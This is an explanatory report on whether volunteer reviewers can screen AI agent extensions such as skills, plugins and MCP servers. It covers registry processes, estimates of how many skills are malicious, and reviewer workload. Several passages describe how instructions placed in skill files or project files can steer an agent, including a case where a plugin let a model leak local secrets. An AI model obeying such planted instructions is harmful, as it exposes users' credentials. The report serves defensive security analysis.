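# Can volunteer human review scale as the safety gate for AI agent extensions?

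## What agent extensions are and who checks them

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act for a user, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. An agent extension is an add-on that changes what the agent knows or can do. Its author is usually someone the user has never met. Authors publish extensions through a registry, which is a service or list where users find and install them. A gate is a check that an extension or update must pass before users can get it.

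Open-source projects have long relied on volunteers for this kind of checking. A community team at WordPress.org, the plugin directory for the website software WordPress, still reviews every new plugin by hand. Coding agents have made extensions much quicker to write, and anyone who runs a registry of agent extensions has to decide whether volunteers could review them too.

### Skills, plugins and MCP servers

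A skill is a folder of written instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which sets out the format, requires only one file in the folder, SKILL.md, with a name and a description at the top and free text below. A complete skill can be five lines long:

```
---
name: meeting-notes
description: Turns rough meeting notes into a short summary. Use when the user pastes notes.
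---
List the decisions first, then who will do what and by when.
```

When the agent starts, it loads the name and description of every installed skill, using roughly 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). It loads the rest of the file, in this case the fifth line, only after deciding that a task calls for the skill. The folder may also hold scripts the agent can run and reference documents it can consult. Agent Skills recommends keeping the main file under 500 lines, so a reviewer might have to read anything from one sentence of English to several hundred lines, plus code.

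A plugin is a bundle. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes its plugins as single downloads that combine skills, tools and connections to outside services. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a plugin can also contain hooks. Red Hat, a software company that published a security guide for plugin maintainers in August 2026, describes these as shell commands that run automatically in every session, before the user has done anything. (WordPress plugins and the plugins for Obsidian, a note-taking app, are older relatives. They extend a website or an app, and need no agent.)

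An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. A weather server would let an agent look up a forecast. Some servers run on the user's machine. Others run on the operator's computers, and the agent reaches them over the network. These remote servers are harder to review because, as Red Hat points out, the operator can change what a server returns without changing the plugin that connects to it.

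### Why an extension can do harm

Once an agent loads a skill, the skill's text becomes part of the model's instructions. The fifth line above is an instruction to put decisions first, and the agent will follow it. A dishonest author could put a harmful instruction in the same place, in equally ordinary English, and the agent might follow that too.

Scripts are a more familiar danger, since they run with the agent's permissions. According to Red Hat, a Claude Code plugin runs without a sandbox and has the user's full access to the terminal, local files and environment variables (settings in which programmers often keep passwords for other services). The skill format also has an experimental field where the author lists tools that the agent may use without further approval. The user has typically approved only the installation. A skill may then call a command that runs a script that contacts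 a server, and nobody asks the user about each step.

An extension can be unsafe even if its author isn't malicious. Red Hat recounts how researchers at Pluto Security found that Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace, let files in a stranger's project steer the model. In tests with Claude Opus 4.6, all five attempts made the model leak local secrets. Anthropic closed the report, saying the plugin was working as designed because the user had already chosen to trust the project folder. Reviewers would therefore have to look for honest mistakes as well as bad intent, and would need a rule for cases like this one, where the researchers and the company disagreed about whether there was a fault.

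### The path of a submission

Suppose the author of the meeting-notes skill wraps it in a plugin and offers it to Anthropic's directory. Under Anthropic's instructions for plugin authors, the author puts the plugin in a repository on GitHub, the code-hosting site, then enters its address in a web portal, answers some questions about data handling and submits it. The directory checks the newest version against its rules and runs a security scan. If the version fails, the author has to fix it. If the scan turns up certain findings, an Anthropic reviewer reads the version and decides whether to clear it. Once the version has passed every check, the author asks for publication and, by default, a reviewer publishes it. People usually mean this kind of checking before listing when they talk about review.

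A month later the author rewrites the fifth line, and the registry can check the extension again. Anthropic's directory scans the change as a new version and keeps serving the old one until the new one is published. For some plugins a reviewer publishes every version, while for others Anthropic lets later versions go live automatically if they pass the scan. A registry that doesn't check updates is in effect approving the author, since users may get text that no reviewer has read.

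Users can also report problems with an extension. ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, accepts reports from any signed-in user. Under OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub can hide a suspect listing or hold a publisher's future releases until someone investigates. A report protects only people who have not yet installed the extension, and it depends on an earlier user noticing the problem.

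The person installing an extension makes the last check. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* advises users to look at the audit result, the credentials the extension requests, and its owner and source, and to install only what they understand and trust. This advice is sensible but demanding. Red Hat thinks most developers install plugins without reading any of the source code, though it gives no figure. Many agents will also install an extension directly from a repository's address, which bypasses the registry and leaves the user's own check as the only one.

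### Who the checkers are

Volunteer reviewers receive no pay for their work from the registry or a sponsor. Sponsored reviewers also sit on community teams, but an outside company pays for their time. Some registries use their own staff as reviewers, and nearly all now use automated checks, which range from simple format tests to language models that read the code.

WordPress calls both unpaid and sponsored reviewers volunteers, which makes them easy to confuse. Older wording in WordPress' *Plugin Developer FAQ* described the plugin team as "100% volunteers", all with full-time jobs elsewhere. But WordPress' *Plugin review team update* (2023) welcomed six "sponsored volunteers" who were contributing over 50 hours a week. If that figure is for the six together, it comes to about one working day each. WordPress' *Update on the status of the team* (2026) invited companies to lend their employees'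 time or support individual volunteers, and thanked existing sponsors for helping with costs such as heavy use of AI. The WordPress record is the best available on this subject, but because it comes from a mixed team with some financial support, it probably overstates what unpaid reviewers could do alone.

The official MCP Registry is hard to classify for a similar reason. The Model Context Protocol project presented the registry as a community effort in its launch announcement and named maintainers from PulseMCP, GitHub and Anthropic. Their employers may well pay them for this work, but the announcement gives only their affiliations.

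### Who checks what

What each registry stores affects what anyone there can check. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry stores descriptions of servers and pointers to them. The MCP project has not given the working group in charge a remit to host or run the code. The registry verifies that a publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name. The MCP documentation leaves security scanning to the package registries that host the code and the marketplaces that reuse the entries. MCP's *Moderation policy* says users "should assume minimal-to-no moderation", and maintainers remove bad entries after they are published.

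Sources disagree about how Anthropic checks the plugins in its directory. Red Hat wrote in August 2026 that the Claude Code marketplace had no centralized vetting. Anthropic's own plugin page mentions a basic automated review, with a further review for plugins that carry an "Anthropic Verified" badge. The submission instructions, which describe the fuller process of scans and reviewers covered above, are the most specific of these accounts and probably the most current. Red Hat's description still fits plugins that users install from elsewhere. The instructions mention a reviewer reading a version only if the scan has held it. If a version passes, they mention only that a reviewer publishes it, so it is unclear whether the reviewer reads it first.

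Extension authors typically propose new entries to community lists on GitHub through a pull request, a suggested change to a shared repository, which a maintainer accepts or rejects. The entry is normally a link to the author's own repository. heise online's *MCP Registry launched* mentions a long, well-kept list of MCP servers that existed before the official registry.

The two older directories both changed their review procedures in 2026. Until May, a small team of Obsidian staff reviewed only the first version of each plugin, by hand. On 12 May, kepano (2026) announced in *The future of Obsidian plugins* that an automated system would review every version and staff would turn to popular, featured and flagged plugins. WordPress.org kept its manual first review and, in June, added a delay, called a cooldown, between an author's release and its distribution to users. According to WordPress'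 *Automated Security Review*, several AI models and a malware scanner examine the changes during the cooldown, and the system blocks releases with a high risk score.

The position in late 2026 is as follows.

| Registry | Before listing | At each update | After listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Automated audit; open to any publisher | Automated audit | Staff and moderators act on reports; some account penalties are automatic |
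| Official MCP Registry | Automated check of the publisher's identity, none of the code | Same identity check | Maintainers remove entries that users flag |
| Anthropic's plugin directory | Automated scan; staff read held versions and, by default, publish each one | Same, though some plugins' passing versions go live automatically | Staff conduct ongoing reviews |
| Community lists on GitHub | A maintainer, often a volunteer, accepts or rejects a pull request | Usually nobody | The maintainer can delete the link |
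| WordPress.org | Volunteer and sponsored reviewers | Cooldown and automated review; the team hears appeals | The team can close a plugin |
| Obsidian | Automated review | Automated review | Company staff inspect flagged and popular plugins |

None of the three agent registries that run as services (ClawHub, the MCP Registry and Anthropic's directory) uses volunteers to approve extensions before publication. ClawHub does have people who review doubtful cases, but only after the automated checks or a complaint. OpenClaw calls these reviewers staff, though in an open-source project they may be unpaid. On the community lists, volunteer maintainers do approve entries before they are listed, but they approve only a link, and the software behind the link can change afterward.

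Volunteer review as a gate seems rare among agent registries, though other registries exist and one of them may use it. This limits what anyone can claim about it, because nobody has watched a volunteer team try to review every skill submitted to a large registry. The nearest case is WordPress.org, where people rather than programs still decide on each new plugin, but the comparison is imperfect. One of the most common reasons WordPress gives for rejecting a plugin is unescaped output, a coding error with a known fix that reviewers can be trained to spot. A skill may contain no code, so the reviewer has to judge whether each instruction makes sense given the skill's purpose. Red Hat regards that kind of reading as the only real defence for skill files.

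Whether volunteer review could work as a safety gate depends first on how many submissions arrive and how much time people will give to them. It also depends on detection, because a team that reviews every submission but misses the harmful ones has only delayed them. Updates multiply the work, and if a registry doesn't review them, its first approval no longer covers the current code. Attackers also target reviewers and established authors, and someone who takes over a maintainer's account may be able to avoid review entirely. Money might pay for more hours, better reading or both, and software already does most of the first checking in the table above. How much each of these factors matters depends on how many of the extensions now arriving are harmful.

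## How common harmful extensions are

Estimates of the share of malicious skills range from 0.16% to about 17%, and surveys that count every security weakness give higher figures. Much of the spread comes from differences in what people counted as harmful. Most of the rest comes from a few attackers who publish skills by the hundred, so the result depends heavily on when the count is made.

### Malicious, vulnerable and over-powerful extensions

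A malicious extension is written to do harm, such as stealing the user's passwords. A vulnerable extension has a flaw that a third party could exploit, whatever its author intended. An over-powerful extension has more access than its job requires, as the meeting-notes skill would if it could read the user's email. One extension can be all three.

Powerful capabilities are common in agent extensions and don't by themselves make an extension harmful. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, searched the text of 64,324 ClawHub skills from June 2026 for signs of twelve sensitive capabilities. They found at least one in 85% of the skills, and signs of running shell commands in 58%. The search was broad (a web address could count as a sign of network access), so a match shows only what the text mentions. But agents need this kind of access for much of their useful work, and a registry that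 refused every powerful skill would have few skills left.

The share of extensions counted as harmful can vary almost twentyfold within one sample, depending on the definition. The security company Snyk examined 3,984 skills, mostly from ClawHub, for its *Technical Report* (2026). It found a security issue of some kind in 36.8% of them and a critical one in 13.4%. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Snyk confirmed malicious payloads in only 76 (1.9%). Carelessness accounts for part of the gap. The Hacker News reported on an analysis, apparently of the same skills, that found flaws exposing users' credentials in 283 (7.1%).

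### The main counts

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 31,132 skills, the number left after filtering a collection made in December 2025, two months after skills first appeared in Claude Code. The skills came from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two sites that index public code repositories. Software searched each skill for risky patterns, and a language model then judged the matches. This process found at least one vulnerability in 8,126 skills, or 26.1%. "Vulnerability" here covers deliberate malice, carelessness and merely dangerous patterns, because the method couldn't reliably tell these apart. The paper also reports that 5.2% of the skills had high-severity patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". That reading seems too strong, since the high-severity list includes reading stored credentials, which legitimate tools often do.

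A month later, an overlapping team surveyed the same two sites using a narrower definition of harm. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted a skill as malicious only if it did something like stealing credentials and its code pointed to intentional abuse. An automated search flagged 4,287 of 98,380 skills. The team ran each flagged skill in an isolated environment baited with fake credentials, and 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers then read the logs and code for all 762, and confirmed a skill as malicious only when both thought malice at least probable. They confirmed 157, or 0.16% of the 98,380. The earlier survey's rate was about 160 times higher, and most of that difference must come from the definitions.

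The figure of 157 is a lower bound. The team reread a sample of 413 rejected candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed, which would add about 80 skills if the sample is typical. Another 93% contained triggers that never fired during the 60-second test. If all of those were malicious, the true rate would be about 4%, but the researchers don't establish how many were.

Malicious skills were much more common in ClawHub's early days. For *ClawHavoc* (2026), Oren Yomtov of the security company Koi had an OpenClaw agent audit all 2,857 skills then in the registry and validated every finding. They identified 341 malicious skills, or 11.9%. By 16 February, Koi's total had reached 824, and the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills. That is at most 7.7%, and less if the 824 includes skills that ClawHub had already removed.

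Two later counts cover nearly all of a much larger ClawHub. Zhao and colleagues collected 66,157 skills on 20 April 2026. They ran and manually reviewed the 2,473 that their scanner flagged, and confirmed 627 as malicious (0.95% of those collected). *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports ClawHub's own automated verdicts from 31 May, which classed 206 of 67,453 skills as malicious and 25,504 as suspicious. The team, from the OpenClaw Foundation and the chip company NVIDIA, describes "suspicious" as a prompt to review a skill before trusting it, and declines to treat any of these numbers as an estimate of how common malicious skills are.

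| Source | Registry and date | What it counted | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | Two index sites, December 2025 | Any vulnerability, deliberate or not | 8,126 of 31,132 | 26.1% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | Same two sites, January 2026 | Intentional abuse, confirmed by running the skill | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Koi | ClawHub, around 1 February 2026 | Malicious, validated by a researcher | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% |
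| Koi, follow-up | ClawHub, 16 February 2026 | Malicious | 824 of more than 10,700 | Up to 7.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues | ClawHub, 20 April 2026 | Malicious, confirmed by hand | 627 of 66,157 | 0.95% |
| Koc and colleagues | ClawHub, 31 May 2026 | Automated verdict of malicious | 206 of 67,453 | 0.31% |
| Koc and colleagues | ClawHub, 31 May 2026 | Automated verdict of suspicious | 25,504 of 67,453 | 37.8% |

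Nearly all of this evidence concerns skills. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study of MCP servers, which found that 7.2% were vulnerable and 5.5% had "tool poisoning", meaning harmful instructions in a tool's description.

### Why the rates differ

Single attackers dominate the counts of malicious skills. Koi attributed 335 of its first 341 to one campaign. Two publishers accounted for 552 of the 627 that Zhao and colleagues confirmed, and one actor made 85 of the 157 in the January survey. Without these dominant sources, the rates fall to about 0.2%, 0.1% and 0.07%. Counts that looked 75 times apart are then within a factor of three of each other. (The bulk skills were still a danger to users, so a registry can't leave them out of its own reckoning.)

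Attackers could publish in bulk with very little effort. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), ClawHub required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old. By 5 February, analysts had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, including 677 to a single account.

Removals lower the later figures. Koi counted during an attack, before ClawHub had cleaned up. When Zhao and colleagues checked again on 15 July, they could still identify only 23 of their 627 skills in the registry. Liu, Wang and colleagues had to leave out 7,353 skills whose repositories had disappeared, and they suspect that malicious ones were overrepresented among them. The registry's growth also lowers the percentage of skills that are malicious. Xiong and Zhang estimate that ClawHub grew from 33,399 listings in March to 65,175 in June, so that percentage would have roughly halved even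 if the number of malicious skills had stayed constant.

ClawHub's verdicts also miss some malicious skills. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found five that ClawHub had left unblocked between February and May 2026. Five is small compared with 67,453, but Unit 42 doesn't present its work as a full count.

Counting copies can make malicious skills look more or less common than they are, depending on whether malicious or harmless skills are copied more often. According to The Hacker News, Bitdefender, another security company, found that attackers often republish a malicious skill under slightly different names. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) downloaded about 296,000 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub for *Context Matters*, and only 238,180 were distinct. A survey that combines several marketplaces without removing copies would count many skills more than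 once.

Holzbauer and colleagues also show that the number of skills a scanner flags can be far from the number that are malicious. In March 2026 the marketplaces' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The team had a language model check 2,887 cases from outside ClawHub, flagged by two other scanners, to see whether the surrounding software project explained the skill's behaviour. Only 15 still looked suspicious. That is 0.52% of the flagged cases, not of all skills, so it can't be compared with the marketplace percentages. The check could also miss a harmful skill if an attacker built a respectable-looking project around it.

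Some of the disagreement between estimates remains unexplained. *ClawdPwned* audited ClawHub when it was about the same size as when Koi examined it, and identified 49 of 2,556 skills (1.9%) as likely malicious. Bitdefender's early estimate, which Unit 42 cites, was about 17%. The *ClawdPwned* figure may be lower because its snapshot was taken before most of the campaign or after the first removals, or because it used a stricter test.

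For an open registry, it seems reasonable to estimate that 0.1% to 1% of listed skills are malicious in ordinary months, with bursts of around 10% during an attack campaign. The rate among submissions, which a gate would have to screen, would probably be higher because they include the skills a registry now removes after listing. A working gate might also lower that rate by discouraging some attackers.

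### What a reviewer has to judge

OpenClaw suggests that anyone installing a skill should know what it claims to do, whether its code matches the claim, and how much damage it could cause. A reviewer needs to check much the same things, and also whether the publisher is who they claim to be.

Comparing a skill's stated purpose with its behaviour is mostly a factual task, such as checking whether it sends data to a server that its description doesn't mention. Hidden behaviour is a useful warning sign. Of the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as harmful, 115 had functions that nobody could have inferred from the public description. One email skill secretly copied every message to an outside address.

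Explaining a mismatch is harder because it requires judging intent. Koc and colleagues describe a skill for controlling a Roku device, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer. The skill did what it advertised but also accepted commands through channels that its description barely disclosed. ClawHub marked it suspicious, and Koc and colleagues regard it as a failure of disclosure without malice.

A reviewer can usually judge whether permissions are proportionate to the task without guessing at motives. Another example from Koc and colleagues is a skill that copies meeting notes to local files using the user's existing login. One scanner gave it the maximum risk score, but ClawHub judged it clean because the access suits the skill's purpose and the skill discloses it. Xiong and Zhang similarly told their human labellers not to flag a skill just because it had a sensitive capability.

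Whether publishers are who they claim to be is also largely a question of fact, but a reviewer may not have the information to answer it. The actor behind 85 of the skills in the January survey impersonated a different brand in each, and Koi found 29 skills with names close to ClawHub's own. The MCP Registry's identity check would expose some impostors, but it can't establish that the owner of a new account is honest. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* notes that no marketplace ties a publication to a verified identity, and that the twelve accounts behind the ClawHub campaign looked like any other new publishers.

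Intent matters most when a skill has both honest and harmful uses. Security testing tools often act as an attacker would, and excluding them lowers Liu, Wang and colleagues' rate from 26.1% to 24.8%. ClawHub called one browser skill malicious although the skill openly advertised ways around websites' bot defences. Unit 42 objected to a financial advice skill that sent users through links earning its publisher a commission. A reviewer would have to decide whether that was fraud or aggressive marketing.

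Trained people disagree about such cases. Two security researchers who labelled 200 skills for Liu, Wang and colleagues spent 15 to 30 minutes on each and initially disagreed on 34 of them (17%), mostly over whether code was a legitimate function or a possible attack. Reviewers can avoid some of these disagreements by judging only what the code does. They could reject any undisclosed transfer of data, invite the author to fix it, and consider intent only when deciding whether to ban the publisher.

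### What a low rate means for a gate

When few submissions are harmful, reviewers spend most of their time on harmless ones. Suppose each review takes 15 to 30 minutes, as it did for those labellers, and the reviewer never misses anything. At the rate Koi first found, about one skill in eight is malicious, so catching one would take two to four hours. At Zhao and colleagues' rate of one in 106, it would take roughly 26 to 53 hours. At the January survey's rate of about one in 630, it would take 160 to 310 hours. Volunteers would also fix some vulnerable skills in that time.

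A low rate also makes a reviewer's suspicions less reliable. Let *p* be the share of submissions that are harmful, *d* the detection rate (the share of harmful submissions that the reviewer flags) and *f* the share of harmless ones flagged by mistake. Precision, the share of flagged submissions that really are harmful, is then:

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

A reviewer might flag 90% of harmful skills and 5% of harmless ones (figures invented for this example). If 11.9% of all skills are harmful, 71% of the skills this reviewer flags will be harmful. That share falls to 15% if 0.95% of all skills are harmful, and to 3% if 0.16% are. At the lowest rate, about 97 of every 100 flagged skills are harmless, and someone has to spend more time clearing them. Automated searches have the same problem. Zhao and colleagues confirmed about one in four of their scanner's candidates, and Liu,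 Chen and colleagues about one in 27.

Bulk attacks take less review time to stop than these averages suggest. The 85 brand-impersonating skills shared 26 identical lines, so a reviewer who had recognised one could have rejected the others in moments. Malicious skills that resemble no known campaign take much longer to find. Without its two largest publishers, the April count comes to about one malicious skill in 875. Reviewers would have to read for 220 to 440 hours to find each one, and their attention may slip long before then.

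## Submission volume against reviewer hours

A review team works as a gate only if it reviews submissions about as fast as they arrive. WordPress.org has published enough about its queue since 2023 to check whether its team does this. In spring 2026, its volunteer and sponsored reviewers cleared a backlog of about 1,050 plugins even though submissions were at a record high. But the largest agent registry receives several times as many submissions, and its developers admitted early on that they couldn't keep up.

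### How a queue grows

Suppose a team has *N* reviewers, each of them gives *h* hours a week, and one review takes *t* hours. The number of reviews the team can finish in a week is:

capacity = *N* × *h* / *t*

Ten reviewers who each give five hours, and who need half an hour per review, can finish 100 a week. If *A* submissions arrive each week and *A* is larger than capacity, the queue grows by the difference:

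weekly growth of the queue = *A* − capacity

With 110 arrivals a week, this team falls behind by only 10 a week, but after a year 520 submissions are waiting and a new author waits about five weeks. If the team then recruits two more people and raises its capacity to 120 a week, the queue shrinks by only 10 a week and takes another year to clear.

Waits lengthen even before arrivals reach capacity, because submissions come in bunches and some take longer to review. In the standard textbook case, with one reviewer and random arrivals and review times, the average time from submission to finished review is 1/(capacity − *A*) weeks, where *A* is the average number of submissions per week. If the maintainer of a community list can handle 10 pull requests a week, the average time is half a week when 8 arrive per week, two weeks when 9.5 arrive, and ten weeks when 9.9 arrive.

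Bunching matters much less for a large team. The same formula gives a wait of under a day for a team that can finish 700 reviews a week and receives 690. A long queue at a large registry therefore usually means submissions have exceeded capacity for weeks.

The model treats *t* as fixed and assumes that each submission needs one review. Neither was true at WordPress.org.

### WordPress.org in 2023

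For years the WordPress plugin directory depended heavily on one reviewer, Mika Epstein, who looked at 5,297 new plugins in the year before stepping down. That is about 100 a week, when the directory was receiving 100 to 150, according to the recruitment post *Contribute to the Plugins Team!* (2026). Six new members took over in 2023, and the queue grew. In September of that year, WP Tavern's *WordPress Plugin Review Team Onboards New Members* reported 1,260 plugins in the queue and a wait of at least 91 days. Dividing the queue by the wait suggests that the team was finishing at most about 97 first reviews a week, slightly too few to keep up with submissions.

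The new reviewers initially took two hours per plugin, then one hour, and then 10 to 20 minutes, according to the team's posts from that year, the latest of which is *Turning the Tide*. If the six had spent all of their combined 50 or so weekly hours on first reviews, they could have finished 25 a week at two hours each, 50 at one hour, and 150 to 300 at the fastest pace. Only the fastest pace would have kept up with the 100 to 150 plugins arriving each week. The reviewers also handled reports of rule-breaking, changes of plugin ownership and a backlog of security reports, which may be why more than 1,200 plugins were still waiting some time after first reviews had sped up.

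Practice and software each explain some of the gain. The team improved an internal tool that caught the most common coding mistakes and drafted the reply to the author. But the first review also became smaller. Reviewers started with the quickest checks, wrote to the author as soon as they found one or two problems that would block approval, and left the in-depth review until the author had fixed those.

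Doing a quick look before the full review saved time because about half of all authors never replied. Suppose the quick look takes 15 minutes and the full review an hour (invented figures). If half the authors reply, the average submission takes 45 minutes instead of 60. This order also makes sense for a safety gate, since a plugin doesn't reach users if its author never replies. However, 10 to 20 minutes is only how long it took to find a reason to say "not yet". Establishing that a plugin was safe took longer, and the team gave no figure for that.

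### The surge of 2025 and 2026

Plugin submissions to WordPress.org rose from about 200 a week at the start of 2025 to about 330 at the end. A team of the same size reviewed 12,713 plugins that year, 40.6% more than in 2024, and tried to keep the wait for a first review under a week. In *A Year in the Plugins Team*, Perez credits better tools for the stable queue. The team had added more than 80 features and checks to its internal scanner, which searches each plugin for hundreds of possible issues that a reviewer then confirms or dismisses.

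Even with better tools, WordPress's plugin reviewers fell behind in early 2026. According to WordPress, the queue grew from 301 plugins at the start of February to 580 at the end of the month and roughly 1,050 by mid-April, an average increase of about 70 a week. Around 500 plugins were arriving each week, so the team must have been finishing about 430. That shortfall of one-seventh more than tripled the queue in ten weeks.

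The queue then fell quickly, from 827 plugins waiting for a first review on 20 April to 478 on 4 May, according to the team's weekly reports. About 530 plugins were arriving each week, so review capacity had risen to around 700 a week. WordPress says the queue reached zero within a few weeks of its peak, and that the team completed nearly 3,000 first reviews in May, compared with about 1,100 in May 2025. Submissions meanwhile reached a record of around 700 a week.

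Experienced reviewers who put in extra hours or worked faster probably contributed more to the increase in reviews than the three recruits to whom WordPress gives much of the credit. The recruits joined in early April and trained for about two months, so the queue peaked and emptied while they were still learning. To account for the whole increase, each recruit would have had to complete about 90 first reviews a week, or more than 22 hours' work at 15 minutes each. WordPress doesn't publish its reviewers' hours, so outsiders can't tell whether the experienced reviewers worked longer or faster. Longer hours might not be sustainable, and faster reviews might have missed more problems.

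The pace has lasted so far. In the week before 7 September 2026, developers submitted 878 plugins, and only 160 were waiting for a first review, slightly more than a day's submissions. Dubey (2026), in *Should You Submit a Plugin to WordPress.org in 2026?*, reports 507 submissions for a week later that month. The lower figure may reflect a lull or a different counting method.

### Plugins that come back

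Most plugins need more than one review. The team did over 58,000 reviews in 2025, about four and a half per plugin, and approved 5,415 plugins. For another 38.7% of the plugins it reviewed, the author did not reply. A capacity figure that counts only first reviews therefore leaves out most of the reviews, though reviewing a corrected plugin is presumably quicker.

The weekly reports separate these cases. The figures below come from *Plugins Team: 20 Apr 2026*, *Plugins Team: 4 May 2026* and later reports from June and late summer. "Returned cases" are plugins that have had a first review and are waiting for the team again, including those whose reviewer has not yet sent the email.

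| Report, 2026 | Submitted in the past week | Waiting for first review | Returned cases waiting on the team | Waiting on authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | 522 | 827 | 391 | 3,673 |
| 4 May | 546 | 478 | 542 | 3,750 |
| 8 June | 673 | 207 | 832 | 3,763 |
| 14 June | 759 | 69 | 737 | 3,937 |
| 31 August | 815 | 167 | 590 | 3,958 |
| 7 September | 878 | 160 | 683 | 4,050 |

The reports also give a total for everything "in the queue", which was 4,891 on 20 April and 4,893 on 7 September. That total is almost useless for measuring the reviewers' workload, because about four-fifths of it is plugins whose authors haven't replied.

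The two middle columns describe the workload better, and they show a less dramatic recovery. Between 20 April and 8 June the queue for first review fell by 620, but returned cases rose by 441, so the total number of plugins waiting on the team fell only from 1,218 to 1,039. Reviewers had shortened the first-review queue partly by moving plugins into the returned queue. By 7 September the total was 843, about 31% below April, which is a considerable achievement given that weekly submissions had risen by 68%.

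Correspondence also takes time. The team sent 3,594 email replies in the week before 7 September. Assuming even two minutes per reply, that would come to about 120 hours, though some replies are probably automatic.

### What happened at OpenClaw

There is much less direct evidence about agent extensions. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that in February 2026, during the first wave of malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's developers acknowledged that they couldn't review the large number of submitted skills in time. At 15 minutes per skill, one person would have needed about 714 hours, or 18 weeks of full-time work, to read the 2,857 skills that Koi audited at about that time.

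The same maintainers also faced a surge of pull requests in the project's own code repository. Bathija (2026), in *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw*, counted two a week in December 2025 and 3,400 a week by February. Maintainers merged (accepted) about 48% of pull requests before the surge and fewer than 9.3% afterwards. Bathija works at Greptile, which sells automated code review and counts OpenClaw among the projects it reviews, so Greptile benefits if readers conclude that human reviewers can't keep up. Pull requests also differ from skills, because a maintainer has to fit each proposed change into the agent's existing code, while a skill can be approved or refused on its own.

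The merged share fell from 48% to 9.3%, but the maintainers may have been accepting some 300 times as many changes as before. At two pull requests a week, 48% is about one merge a week, and a percentage drawn from so few cases is unreliable. At 3,400 a week, 9.3% would be about 316 merges. The study doesn't report how many of the other pull requests anyone read, how many were duplicates, or how many were still open.

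Duplicates were common. More than ten people independently tried to add the same search provider, four of them under identical titles. Six people fixed the same bug in another search feature. Bathija attributes this to contributors relying on the same few coding agents, which found the same problems and proposed the same solutions. A maintainer can dismiss a duplicate quickly, but only after recognising it.

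One contributor opened 106 pull requests in a single day, with a median gap of three seconds. At 15 minutes each, a reviewer would need more than 26 hours to read them all. Volunteer review developed when writing a change took longer than checking it, but now checking takes longer. Maintainers seem to have responded by relying on contributors' records, or at least their decisions correlate with those records. They merged 8.2% of pull requests from first-time contributors and 18.6% of those from people who had made more than five.

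OpenClaw's maintainers describe the period similarly in GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). Peter Steinberger, who started the project, calls the submissions "prompt requests". Josh Lehman recalls contributors with several hundred submissions open at once, produced by automated systems that searched the code for issues. The maintainers coped partly by using AI tools to review AI-written code. They also began routinely correcting submissions themselves instead of sending them back, which saves a round of correspondence but makes the reviewer a co-author.

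Not all the maintainers describe the effect on their own lives as bad. Lehman says agents free up time to play with three small children, and Sally O'Malley mentions colleagues announcing in the team's channel that they are taking a few hours off. Several of the maintainers work for the OpenClaw Foundation or for software companies, so the labour isn't purely unpaid.

### How long volunteers keep going

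*N* and *h* in the capacity formula aren't fixed, because volunteers can leave whenever they like. Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* reports an older survey of open-source maintainers in which 22% had quit a project and another 36% had considered it. Their most common reasons were competing demands from life and work (54%), loss of interest (51%) and burnout (44%), while 38% said they weren't paid enough to make the work worthwhile. It's FOSS's *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away* cites a survey by Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers, in which 60% received no payment.

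These surveys cover software maintainers, and reviewing strangers' extensions may be more tedious than maintaining software, or less. They don't give a yearly departure rate, which a registry would need for planning. They also seem to predate the worst of the AI-written submissions. More recent evidence comes from individual projects. For example, maintainers of the game engine Godot reported severe exhaustion from low-quality AI-generated pull requests, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Code Overwhelms Open Source Maintainers, Causing Burnout* (2026).

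Security reports are a closer comparison to extension review because a maintainer has to decide whether each stranger's claim is true. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* that a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week. He said some projects were now getting hundreds at once, and each report could take two to eight hours. At that rate, the old load was 4 to 24 hours a week, and a batch of 100 reports would take 200 to 800 hours.

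The best-documented case is curl, a data-transfer tool with perhaps thirty billion installations. In 2025 fewer than 5% of its security reports were legitimate, and in February 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, shut down the programme that paid for them. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that worthless AI-written reports had stopped being an issue and that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to around 15 or 16%. But better reports did not solve the problem, because the project was receiving about twice as many as in 2025.

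By late May curl was getting more than one report a day, most of them long and detailed. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg in *The pressure* saying that he was working more than ever before, so much that his wife voiced concern. Good reports take maintainers longer to handle than worthless ones, because each problem has to be understood, fixed and published. Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* describes how curl's October release dealt with 22 vulnerabilities at once. The same could happen at a registry. If coding agents make skills better written, reviewers will have fewer easy rejections and more submissions to read in full.

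Reviewer numbers also change for ordinary reasons. The separate WordPress team that reviews themes (website designs) listed 15 reviewers in mid-June 2026 and 12 in late August, perhaps because of holidays. That drop of one-fifth is larger than the shortfall that made the plugin queue grow that spring.

### How many volunteers a registry would need

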